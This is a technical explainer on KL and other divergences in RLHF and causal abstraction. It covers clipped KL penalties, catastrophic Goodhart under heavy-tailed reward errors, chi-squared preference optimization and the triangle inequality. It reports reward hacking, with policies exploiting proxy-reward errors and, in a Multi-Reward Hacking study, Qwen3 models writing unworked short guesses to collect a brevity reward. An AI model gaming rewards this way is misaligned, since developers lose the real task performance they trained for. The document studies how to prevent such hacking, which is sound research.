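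Developers often clip the log ratio of each sampled answer at some threshold τ to reduce noise, but this removes reverse KL's advantage. Tang and colleagues show that clipping changes the objective, and that more samples do not correct the change. After clipping, no answer receives a penalty above βτ, however rare it was under the reference model. With β = 0.1 and τ = 5, a model that always gives one particular answer beats the reference model on the penalized objective if that answer's reward is more than 0.5 above the reference average. Tang and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, which limits the damage. With an unbounded reward, clipped reverse KL fails in the same way as TV.

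### A heavy-tailed example

Suppose that under the reference model, the error in the reward exceeds t with probability t⁻³ for every t above 1. The error then has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87, and it exceeds a million with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Now suppose a policy raises that last probability to 10⁻⁵ and otherwise behaves like the reference model.

The average error rises by at least 10⁻⁵ × 10⁶ = 10. (The actual rise is 15, because errors above a million average 1.5 million.) The reverse KL is about

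10⁻⁵ × ln(10⁻⁵ / 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 0.0003 nats.

If the errors were normal with the same standard deviation, a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats could raise their average by only about 0.02. The chi-squared divergence for the change is much larger, at (10⁻⁵)² / 10⁻¹⁸ = 10⁸. Limiting chi-squared to 1 would have kept the rise to at most 0.87.

A limit on chi-squared also fails when the error has infinite variance. If the error exceeds t with probability t^(−1.5), a policy can put a probability of 10⁻⁸ on errors above 10¹⁰. This adds about 300 to the average error, but chi-squared is only 0.1. The policy makes those answers ten million times more likely, so a cap on the density ratio would still prevent the change.

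### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that reverse KL fails for any heavy-tailed distribution, because another distribution exists with an average as high as one likes and a reverse KL as small as one likes. Their construction gives the values above t a total probability of c/t, which adds roughly c or more to the average. The KL is at most about (c/t) × log(1/F(t)), where F(t) is the original probability of exceeding t. Heavy-tailed means that log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the KL shrinks to zero as t rises. They also prove that for a light-tailed distribution, a small KL allows only a small change in the average.

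To extend the result to language models, Kwa and colleagues multiply the probability of every answer scoring above t by one factor and the probability of every other answer by another. Answers with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, so by the chain rule the KL between the original and reweighted models equals the KL between their distributions of reward. The proof assumes, as in ordinary RLHF, that each token is appended to the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text.

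Now suppose true quality is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed. Some policies then have an enormous proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the reference model. Because their divergence is tiny, their average true quality is almost the same as the reference model's, despite the much higher proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

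The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. With heavy-tailed errors, the penalized objective has no maximum, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both keep growing, possibly along with true quality. They think the failure is more likely in two other setups. In the first, the developer maximizes a bounded function of the average reward, minus the KL. Past some point, extra reward adds almost nothing to the objective, so the best way to improve it is to shrink the KL, and true quality falls back to its starting level. In the second, the developer holds KL at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some of their experiments. The model can then raise its reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and offset some of the KL they add by giving up quality elsewhere. The argument for this second case rests on a toy model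 and has no proof.

Developers can also look for extreme rewards in the training logs. Training usually can't reinforce an extreme answer until the model has produced it, and if one answer in 100,000 earned enough reward to move the average, that reward would stand out. This defence weakens if a future model can work out how the reward is calculated and exploit it without practice.

### Independence between error and quality

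Kwa and colleagues prove that if error X and true quality V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then lowering the KL penalty's weight β raises true quality without limit. This is because the optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(U/β), where U = V + X is the reward. That factor equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β), so V and X stay independent, and V has the same distribution as it would with a perfect reward. The argument requires tails lighter than any exponential, such as those of a normal distribution. With exponential tails, the objective has no maximum when β is small enough.

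Errors in the reward still reduce the improvement in true quality that a given KL yields. If the error is independent of true quality, both are normally distributed, and the error has three times the variance, the improvement is half what it would be with a perfect reward.

Independence is a strong assumption, and natural ways of weakening it fail. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. When V lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2, and otherwise it is zero. The proxy is then right on average at every level of quality, and its errors are light-tailed. But almost all the very high scores come from mediocre answers with large errors, so selecting for ever higher scores never pushes average quality above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because within the middle band a higher V still makes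 a high score likelier.)

In real reward models, errors are probably not independent of true quality. Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that true quality eventually declines as a model optimizes a learned reward. Independent, light-tailed errors would not produce that decline. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the features that inflate a reward model's score are undesirable. They conclude that KL regularization alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked.

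### Whether the problem is only KL's

Kwa and colleagues argue that heavy tails are also dangerous for methods other than KL penalties. They consider an optimizer that picks at random among all answers whose score U is above a threshold, and they assume that the error in U is independent of true quality V. If the error's tail is regular and sufficiently heavier than V's, average true quality returns to its original level as the threshold rises, because a huge score nearly always comes from a huge error and ordinary quality. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, average true quality rises without limit.

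This shows that unlimited selection fails, but not that selection fails under every limit. A quantilizer picks at random above a threshold, and raising that threshold indefinitely sends q to zero, so the density ratio and chi-squared both go to infinity. A fixed limit on chi-squared bounds the average error for every error distribution with finite variance, including many heavy-tailed ones. No fixed KL limit above zero gives this guarantee.

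The other remedy is to change the reward. A bounded reward cannot be heavy-tailed, and researchers training agents on Atari games routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can introduce its own errors. An agent trading stocks faces heavy-tailed profits and losses, and with clipped rewards it would have no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a bad one.

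### How heavy the tails are in practice

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the reward distributions of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. A model with a maximum text length has a finite set of possible answers, so its reward has a maximum and can't be strictly heavy-tailed. They therefore asked whether a heavy-tailed distribution describes the rewards well over their actual range.

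Each reward model scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic reference model. The Pythia model's rewards on random tokens were roughly normally distributed, as were Starling's on the Llama texts. The distribution of Starling's rewards on random tokens was ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

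Random samples rarely reach extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also ran a search that changes tokens step by step to raise Starling's score. The best text it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of about −0.33, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. Reverse KL guards well against an exploit this improbable, because a policy that used the text 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 in reward for 13.35 nats of KL. For the same KL, keeping only the top one in 630,000 of Llama's own answers would raise the reward far more.

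The evidence supports light tails for these two models, though it is indirect. Kwa and colleagues measured the proxy reward rather than its error, and they searched only a tiny part of the space of possible texts. Both reward models score the text itself, whereas rewards that depend on outcomes in the world, such as profit, are much more likely to be heavy-tailed.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

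A KL limit can also fail to protect against a bounded reward that is badly wrong about answers the data hardly cover. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, study this problem for a developer who has n comparisons between answers from the reference model and cannot collect more. They measure how well the data cover a policy π by the average of π/π_ref under π, which equals 1 + χ² and is higher when coverage is poorer. For a policy that always gives one answer, this average is 1 divided by that answer's reference probability.

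If the learned reward has a root-mean-square error of ε on the reference model's answers, it can overestimate the reward of a policy π by at most about ε√(1 + χ²). A penalty of βχ² eventually grows faster than this, so the overestimate minus the penalty is at most ε²/(4β) + β for any policy. A KL penalty gives no comparable bound, because KL can stay small while chi-squared and the possible overestimate become very large.

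Huang and colleagues turn this into a training method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), by changing one line of DPO. Where DPO uses log(π/π_ref), χPO uses π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref) and clips large differences in this value between the two answers being compared. The corresponding penalty is reverse KL plus half the chi-squared divergence, with the KL term included only to keep probabilities above zero. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the χPO optimum makes no answer more than about 9 times as likely as the reference model does, compared with 22,000 times under KL alone. As β falls, the χPO limit rises roughly in proportion to 1/β, while the KL limit rises exponentially in 1/β.

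Their main theorem bounds how far χPO can fall short of any other policy π*. If β suits π*, the gap is, with high probability, at most a constant times √(C/n), where C is the coverage number of π*. DPO's guarantee depends instead on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent, a point also made in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). A few badly covered answers can therefore spoil DPO's guarantee even when a good, well-covered answer is available.

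An example adapted from Huang and colleagues shows the difference. Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons and four possible answers. The reference model gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare answers each have a probability of 1 in 2,000, and one is worth 1 and the other 0. The fourth answer, also worth 0, has the remaining probability. There is about a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, so the learner cannot tell which is good. Suppose this happens and the learner guesses wrong.

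| Policy, with β = 0.05 | Safe answer | Wrongly favoured answer | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.05% | 0.25 |
| DPO | 4% | 96% | 0.02 |
| χPO | 99% | 0.5% | 0.50 |

A larger β helps DPO, but DPO's best result in this example is about 0.47. Huang and colleagues prove that, as n grows, DPO's best result approaches the safe answer's reward much more slowly than χPO's. The example also shows a known oddity of DPO, which is that it can lower the probability of every answer in its training data, including the preferred ones.

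χPO gives up something for this protection. If the learner had guessed right, DPO would have earned 0.98 and χPO still only 0.50. With even odds on the guess, the two methods earn the same on average, so χPO's benefit here is that it refuses a gamble. That is valuable when a wrong answer does real harm, and less so when the developer can easily test the result and start again.

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summarizing Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged how often each trained model's summaries beat a baseline.

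| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one training pass, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the noise. χPO does better when training runs too long or the penalty is weak. Part of this advantage comes from a stronger penalty, since χPO adds a chi-squared term to the KL term at the same β, and its models stayed much closer to the reference in KL. The experiment shows that χPO is less sensitive to bad settings than DPO, but not that it performs better when both are well tuned.

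The theorem requires that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the trained model can represent the optimal policy. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have the same kind of guarantee for arbitrary preferences, which may be circular. The constant in the theorem also contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the largest possible reward. At R = 5, this factor exceeds 22,000. Viano and colleagues remove it by also collecting ratings of how much better one answer is than the other, which reduces the reward error itself. The ratings have to be reasonably accurate, though the guarantees tolerate some noise.

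### Penalizing visited states instead of actions

For an agent that acts over many steps, the developer also has to choose which distributions to compare. In 2024 Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan proposed comparing the states that two policies visit, instead of the actions they take in each state. In one of their examples, a car drives on a cliff road, and a slightly higher chance of a sharp turn leads to disaster.

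Suppose the reference driver has a 1 in 100,000 chance of turning off a cliff each second, and the trained driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The KL divergence between their actions is only 0.0036 nats per second. But over 1,000 seconds, the trained driver has a 63% chance of going over the cliff, compared with 1% for the reference driver. Because the car can't return to the road afterward, the distribution of visited states changes drastically. Conversely, a new pattern of light and heavy braking could change many actions and barely affect where the car goes.

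For a chatbot answering a single prompt, penalizing divergence in actions is the same as penalizing divergence in states if the developer compares whole answers, because the final state is the complete text. An agent that changes files or moves objects can reach the same state through different sequences of actions, and a penalty on states leaves it free to choose among those sequences.

Kwa and colleagues point out that a KL penalty on states has the same weakness against heavy tails. In *Correlated Proxies* (2025), Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a chi-squared penalty on visited states, and the Cauchy–Schwarz bound explains the choice. Scale U and V so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and let r be their correlation there. Then U = rV + √(1 − r²) W, where W has a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with V. The chi-squared limit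 applies to W, so

average of V under π ≥ ( average of U under π − √((1 − r²) χ²) ) / r.

If the proxy and true quality have a correlation of r = 0.8 under the reference policy and the chi-squared divergence is 4, a policy that raises the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations must raise true quality by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If the proxy rises by 1.2 or less, the inequality doesn't guarantee any improvement. The inequality requires a positive correlation under the reference policy and finite variances, but the error can be heavy-tailed and can depend on quality.

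### How each direction of KL registers an invented behaviour

A developer can also use a divergence to detect reward hacking after it has happened. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on maths problems with the average of two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for an answer under 200 tokens. Qwen3-1.7B learned to write a guess of about nine tokens with no working. It solved 14% of problems within four attempts, compared with 48% when correctness was the only reward. In another test, the second reward was for any negative final answer, and the model gave negative answers almost every time.

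To find out which reward leads to a shortcut, Li and colleagues train a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and measure its KL from the original. As argued above, forward KL stays small when a new behaviour has a small probability, however strange the behaviour is. Li and colleagues prove that reverse KL, by contrast, keeps growing as the behaviour becomes rarer under the original model. In their example, the original is a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the policy adds a second peak six units away with 5% of the probability. Forward KL is then 0.05 and reverse KL is 0.70.

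The table gives the measured KL in nats per token.

| Model and extra reward | Reverse KL, extra reward | Reverse KL, correctness | Forward KL, extra reward | Forward KL, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, short answer | 3.47 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, negative answer | 4.25 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-4B, short answer | 4.18 | 1.01 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B, negative answer | 1.46 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

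Reverse KL is higher for the extra reward than for correctness in every row. Forward KL doesn't distinguish the two rewards in the first row, and in the third it is higher for correctness, which wrongly suggests that correctness is the reward that invites a shortcut. On programming tasks, both directions ranked the rewards correctly, and reverse KL separated them more widely.

The result depends on dividing the divergence by answer length. The short-answer copy of Qwen3-1.7B writes answers of nine tokens, so its total divergence from the original is only about 31 nats. A copy trained for correctness diverges by only 0.29 nats per token, but its answers are hundreds of tokens long, so its total is probably larger. An ordinary RLHF penalty sums the divergence over the whole answer and could therefore penalize honest reasoning more than the shortcut.

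This may help explain why a KL penalty did not fix training on the summed rewards. With β = 0.01, the models still collapsed into short guesses and reached only about 40% of the accuracy achieved by training on correctness alone. With β = 1, they barely learned at all. Both rewards were bounded, so heavy tails did not cause the failure. Changing how the rewards combine worked much better. When Li and colleagues rewarded brevity only in correct answers, Qwen3-1.7B solved 45% of the problems within four attempts and shortened its answers by a third.

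## What is lost without the triangle inequality

A limit on KL divergence applies to two distributions, such as a trained model and its reference, but many arguments involve a third. A researcher may simplify a model and then simplify the result, or a developer may distil a student from another student or replace the reference model partway through training. Each step introduces a small error. Under a metric, the triangle inequality guarantees that the total error is at most the sum of the steps, but KL divergence does not satisfy this inequality, so the total can be far larger.

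### Three coins

Suppose three coins land heads with probability 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01.

| Measure | First to second | Second to third | Sum | First to third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 1.61 |
| KL, arguments swapped | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Chi-squared | 1.78 | 0.82 | 2.60 | 24.3 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.102 | 0.022 | 0.124 | 0.193 |
| Square root of Jensen–Shannon | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
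| Total variation | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Log maximum density ratio | 1.61 | 2.30 | 3.91 | 3.91 |

KL(first‖third) is about two and a half times the sum of KL(first‖second) and KL(second‖third). The second coin is ten times as likely as the third to land heads, which gives a log ratio of 2.30. KL(second‖third) weights that ratio by only 0.1, the second coin's probability of heads. KL(first‖third) averages over tosses of the first coin, so it weights the same ratio by 0.5.

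Chi-squared divergence violates the triangle inequality by a wider margin than KL does. Jensen-Shannon divergence also violates it, but its square root satisfies it. The only metric property that the log maximum ratio lacks is symmetry. It satisfies the triangle inequality because ratios multiply along a chain, so their logarithms add.

KL often behaves like a squared distance, and for bell curves of equal width it is exactly proportional to the squared distance between the centres. If someone walks one metre and then another in the same direction, their squared distance from the start is 4, which is more than the 1 + 1 from adding the squared distances of the two steps.

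The lack of a triangle inequality matters when a developer resets the reference model between rounds of training. Suppose rewards are normally distributed under the original model, and each round reaches the KL-penalized optimum for the same reward. That optimum then becomes the reference for the next round. Ten rounds with penalty coefficient β give the same model as one round with β/10. If each round moves the model by 1 nat, the final model is 100 nats from the original, whereas the triangle inequality would have limited the total to 10.

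### How large the gap can be

For normal distributions, *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest possible direct KL when the two steps are ε₁ and ε₂. For small steps it is about (√ε₁ + √ε₂)². For large steps it grows faster than this, so two steps of 1 nat can give a direct KL of 8.1 nats, and two of 10 nats can give 289. The worst case is three distributions with the same centre, each narrower than the one before. An earlier bound, in *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (2021), was about twice as large for equal small steps. Xiao and colleagues suggest using their result to extend one-step safety guarantees in reinforcement learning to several steps, which requires the relevant distributions to be normal.

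Distributions over text have no such limit. Suppose model A writes a particular long text once in 100 answers, B writes it once in 10,000, and C gives it a log-probability of −1,000, but the models otherwise behave alike. Then KL(A‖B) is 0.036 nats and KL(B‖C) is 0.099, but KL(A‖C) is 9.9. If A is a teacher, B its student and C a student of B, both distillation steps have a low forward KL, yet C has almost no chance of producing a text that A writes once in 100 answers. (Repeated self-distillation can also reduce a model's entropy from round to round.) If C is instead the original model in RLHF, B the model that replaces it as the reference, and A the final model, a developer who adds the reverse KL logged in each stage gets 0.135 nats, about a seventieth of KL(A‖C).

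Rischel and Weichwald (2021) prove in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* that, for three distributions over finitely many outcomes, the KL divergences from the first to the second and from the second to the third can be arbitrarily small while the divergence from the first to the third is arbitrarily large. With infinitely many outcomes, the divergence from the first to the third can be infinite.

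### What KL offers instead

The exact relation between the three divergences is the three-point identity:

KL(P‖R) = KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖R) + Σ (P(x) − Q(x)) log( Q(x) / R(x) ).

For the coins, the last term is the difference in the chance of heads between the first two coins (0.4) times the difference in log odds between the last two (2.40), which gives the missing 0.96 nats. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves that the extra term has a similar form for any P, provided Q and R belong to the same exponential family, such as the softmax distributions or the bell curves. It is the difference in averages between P and Q times the difference in parameters between Q and R. As *On the Search Algorithm for the Output Distribution* (2016) points out, the term's sign determines whether the two steps add up to more or less than the direct KL.

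The identity needs all three distributions, so someone who knows only the two step sizes can't use it. They can still bound the direct KL if they also know the range of log(Q/R), meaning its highest value minus its lowest. The extra term is at most TV(P,Q) times that range, and Pinsker's inequality bounds TV(P,Q) by √(KL(P‖Q)/2). For the coins, this gives a bound of 1.87 nats, close to the true 1.61. A simpler bound, KL(P‖Q) plus the log of the largest Q/R, gives 2.81. Neither bound is much use for the long text above, where the log ratio between B and C is 991.

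The Pythagorean inequality applies when Q is a projection. Let S be a set of distributions that contains every mixture of its members, and let Q be the member of S with the lowest KL(Q‖R). Then for every P in S,

KL(P‖R) ≥ KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖R).

This is the triangle inequality reversed, and the three coins are an example. Among coins with at least a 10% chance of heads, the second coin is the projection of the third, and the first coin also belongs to that set, so the direct KL must be at least the sum. The inequality shows that projecting R onto a set known to contain P always brings it closer to P, but it can't limit an accumulated error. Van Erven and Harremoës extend the inequality to Rényi divergences of other orders, with a different kind of mixture for each order.

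When the set fixes only an average, the inequality becomes an equality, as in the weather forecast earlier. For RLHF, Dymetman derives that if π has the same average reward as the KL-penalized optimum π*, then KL(π‖π_ref) = KL(π‖π*) + KL(π*‖π_ref). So if a trained model is 12 nats from its reference, and the optimum with the same average reward is 8 nats from that reference, the trained model is 4 nats from the optimum.

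Fitting a simpler model Q to P means minimizing KL(P‖Q) over its second argument instead of its first. According to *Geometric Aspects of Data-Processing of Markov Chains* (2022), this direction needs a set closed under a different kind of mixing, which multiplies powers of two distributions and rescales the result. Exponential families have this property. If Q is the family's best fit to P and R is any other member, then KL(P‖R) = KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖R). For example, a researcher might first treat several variables as independent, keeping each one's own distribution, and then simplify those distributions. The total KL is the sum of the errors from the two steps. The set of distributions that a neural network can produce usually isn't closed under either kind of mixing.

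The chain rule helps when successive steps change different parts of the outcome. Suppose a developer first changes how a model writes the second half of a text, given the first half, and later changes how it writes the first half. KL(original‖final) equals the sum of the KL divergences for the two steps. If the developer makes these changes in the opposite order, the sum can differ from KL(original‖final), because the divergence for the second step is averaged over first halves written by the changed model instead of the original.

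### Converting to total variation

When none of these conditions holds, one can convert each KL divergence to a bound on total variation (TV) and add the bounds. Either Pinsker's inequality or the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)), can be used for the conversion. *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) uses both.

| KL in nats | Pinsker's limit on TV | Bretagnolle–Huber limit on TV |
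|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 (no information) | 0.93 |
| 5 | no information | 0.997 |
| 10 | no information | 0.99998 |

*On f-Divergences* (2018) calculates that Pinsker's bound on total variation (TV) is tighter up to a KL divergence of 1.594 nats, and the Bretagnolle–Huber bound is tighter beyond that. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound stays below 1 for any finite KL divergence, but at 10 nats it guarantees very little. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) proves a variant in which 1 − TV is at least 0.69 e^(−KL), so at 10 nats an event that is certain under one distribution must have a probability of at least 0.00003 under the other.

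Because Pinsker's inequality bounds TV by the square root of half the KL, the KL allowed per step shrinks with the square of the number of steps. A KL of 0.02 nats is small enough to keep the total TV below 0.1 in a single step. Over ten equal steps, each TV must stay below 0.01, which requires a KL of 0.0002 nats per step, 100 times smaller.

Converting back to KL loosens the bound further, and it is possible only if R gives every outcome some minimum probability. Berend, Harremoës and Kontorovich (2012), in *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L1 balls*, cite a result that, under some conditions, KL(P‖R) is at most 2 TV × ln(1/r), where r is the smallest probability under R. For the coins, applying Pinsker's inequality to each of the two steps and adding the results gives a TV between P and R of at most 0.77 (the true value is 0.49). Converting this back with r = 0.01 gives a KL of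 at most 7.1 nats, more than four times the true value. For whole texts, ln(1/r) can be in the thousands.

An upper bound on Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence also gives no upper bound on KL. The mixture in the definition of JS gives every outcome at least half the probability that either distribution does, so no log ratio in a JS calculation can exceed ln 2, whereas the log ratios in KL have no limit. Models A and C above have a JS of only 0.0035 but a KL of 9.9 nats. *Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback–Leibler Divergences* derives the tightest lower bound on KL for a given JS, so a large JS does guarantee a large KL. A proof can switch from KL to JS to gain a triangle inequality, but its conclusion must then be stated in terms of JS. One resampling theorem about natural latents failed under KL but holds under JS.

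### Errors in causal abstraction

Researchers in causal abstraction have discussed this choice most openly. A causal model consists of variables and rules for how each depends on its causes, and an intervention sets some variables directly, regardless of their causes. An abstraction replaces a detailed model with a coarser one. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses the example of El Niño, where a few high-level variables stand in for wind speeds and sea temperatures across a grid of the Pacific. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI interpretability, where the detailed model is a neural network and the coarse one is a proposed explanation of what it computes.

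The abstraction error compares two predictions of an intervention's result. One comes from intervening in the coarse model. The other comes from translating the intervention into the detailed model, running that model, and summarizing the result in the coarse model's variables. In Rischel and Weichwald's version, the error is the largest distance between the two predictions over all interventions on the coarse model. Several detailed interventions can implement one coarse intervention, so their definition includes a probability for each detailed one.

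Now suppose a detailed model M has an abstraction M′ with error ε₁, and M′ has an abstraction M″ with error ε₂. Any intervention in M″ has three predictions, all in the variables of M″:

- M″ makes prediction A directly.
- M′ makes prediction B, after one translation down and one summary up.
- M makes prediction C, after two translations down and two summaries up.

By definition, the distance from A to B is at most ε₂. Predictions B and C come from applying the same averaging and summarizing to the predictions of M′ and M. That processing can't increase the distance, so the distance from B to C is at most ε₁. By the triangle inequality, the distance from A to C is then at most ε₁ + ε₂. KL doesn't increase under processing, but it violates the triangle inequality. TV and the square root of JS have both properties the proof needs. The log maximum density ratio has them too, and although it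 is asymmetric, the proof doesn't require symmetry.

Rischel and Weichwald show how KL violates the triangle inequality with a model of a room that has two air conditioners. Each has 100 settings, and the temperature also runs from 1 to 100. The full model M includes both air conditioners, M′ omits the effect of the second, and M″ omits the effects of both. When both are set to 100, the KL is 0.22 from M to M′ and 0.39 from M′ to M″, but 1.52 from M to M″, which is more than the sum of 0.61. The chance of a temperature above 1 is 39% under M and about 1% under M″. (Their figure for M″ is 0.01%, but the distributions they define imply 1.2%.) With the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the two steps are 0.20 and 0.22, and the distance from M to M″ is 0.37, which is less than their sum of 0.42.

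### Which distance each formalism uses

Beckers and colleagues start from a metric on outcomes and let the user choose it, because researchers differ in which wrong predictions they mind, such as those about gender or height. For a deterministic model, they define the error as the largest distance over all interventions and background conditions. For a probabilistic model, they either average the distance over background conditions or take the probability that it exceeds a threshold.

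Rischel and Weichwald chose the square root of JS because it makes errors add and needs no metric on outcomes. They object that such a metric forces modellers to decide how much each newly invented high-level variable matters. They also argue that anyone who knows the model's purpose well enough to choose a metric could test the model on that purpose directly. This second objection is weaker, because people often know that a temperature forecast off by one degree is better than one off by twenty without knowing exactly what they will use it for.

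In their framework, the JS divergence between a real system and a model of it is also the best expected score in a guessing game. The player sees the result of an intervention and states the probability that it came from the system rather than the model, and the answer is scored logarithmically. Experiments can therefore, in principle, measure a model's error against reality.

Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, also use the square root of JS because it lets errors be added, and note that Wasserstein distances could do the same. They point out that a low error does not show that an abstraction is informative. In their example, one abstraction of a model of smoking and lung cancer has an error of 0.385, while another, which reduces the model to a single variable, has an error of zero but carries no information.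 They therefore add measures of how much detail an abstraction loses.

According to Méloux and colleagues, later work by Kekić and colleagues in 2023 and Zhu and colleagues in 2024 returned to KL but averaged it over interventions, which makes the error easier to estimate from samples. Averaging can hide the kind of failure in the air-conditioner example. If every combination of settings is equally likely, the average KL from M to M′ is about 0.00002 nats, because the models differ noticeably in only one combination out of 10,000. Even with a metric, average errors are sure to add only if the first average uses the interventions that the second abstraction will produce.

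Méloux and colleagues tested more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems with known valid and invalid explanations, and on six smaller cases built to expose particular faults. Comparing the two models' ordinary outputs did not reliably expose the faults, whether by KL, JS or another measure. Their own error measure, which found all six, averages over interventions, including those on parts of the system that the explanation treats as irrelevant. The choice of interventions therefore mattered more than the choice of divergence. Because the coarse models in the benchmark were all deterministic, the results are little evidence of whether KL or JS works better inside an abstraction error.

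### What a Wasserstein version requires

Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality, but processing the outcomes can increase it. Rischel and Weichwald give an example with two outcomes that are 1 apart in one model and 2 apart in the next. Relabelling the outcomes doubles the Wasserstein distance between two predictions, although nothing else has changed. Errors add only if each summary is "short", meaning it never moves two outcomes further apart.

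Beckers and colleagues find the same problem in their outcome metric. The total error is at most α if an approximation with error α follows an exact abstraction, but at most kα if the approximation comes first. Here k is the largest factor by which the exact abstraction stretches the distance between the approximate and original predictions. Suppose a model predicts temperature to within 0.1 degrees, and an exact abstraction then reports only "normal" or "too hot", which the modeller places 1 apart. An error of 0.1 that crosses the threshold becomes an error of 1, so k is 10. Under Wasserstein distance, two successive abstractions with errors ε₁ and ε₂ have a total error of at most ε₂ + kε₁, where k is now the largest factor by which the second abstraction can stretch any distance.

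Results about perfect abstractions do not depend on the choice of measure. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) proves that its zero-error result holds for any measure that is zero only when two distributions are equal, and names KL divergence and the Wasserstein, TV and Hellinger distances as examples. It separately uses Wasserstein distance to define how far the true background conditions might lie from the estimated ones. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) defines both a JS distance and a Wasserstein distance.

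Choosing between Wasserstein distance and the square root of JS divergence can reverse the ranking of imperfect abstractions. Suppose the detailed model predicts exactly 20 degrees. One abstraction always predicts 21, and another predicts 20 nine times in ten and 90 otherwise. Wasserstein distance, measured in degrees, favors the first abstraction, with errors of 1 and 7 respectively. The square root of JS favors the second, with errors of 0.83, the maximum possible, and 0.19. KL(detailed‖abstraction) gives the same ranking as JS, since it is infinite for the first and 0.11 for the second. The Wasserstein ranking is clearly more sensible for a thermostat, but it requires a meaningful distance between outcomes, which is available for temperatures but mostly not for sentences.

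## Natural latents: a theorem that failed under KL and was proved under Jensen–Shannon

In 2025, a proof in alignment theory failed because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. The proof was meant to show that resampling a natural latent, a hidden variable that two different agents should both be able to recognize, from a single observation increases its errors by at most a constant factor. This bound holds when the errors are measured with Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, but not with KL.

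### A mirror, goosebumps and the temperature

In cold air, a mirror may fog (X₁) and a person may get goosebumps (X₂), and the temperature (Λ) helps to predict both. Mediation means that, for someone who knows the temperature, the mirror adds almost no information about the skin. Redundancy means that, for someone who has seen either the mirror or the skin, the other adds almost no information about the temperature. A reader proposed this example in the discussion of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), where ∃ means "there exists". The example works only if fog and goosebumps appear at about the same temperature.

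Let P be the true joint distribution of X₁, X₂ and Λ. Each condition corresponds to a simpler distribution built from pieces of P:

- M = P(Λ) P(X₁|Λ) P(X₂|Λ), in which the observables are independent given the latent.
- Q = P(X₁,X₂) P(Λ|X₁), in which the latent depends only on X₁.
- S = P(X₁,X₂) P(Λ|X₂), in which the latent depends only on X₂.

Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors as KL(P‖M), KL(P‖Q) and KL(P‖S). The second equals the average information that X₂ gives about Λ to someone who already knows X₁.

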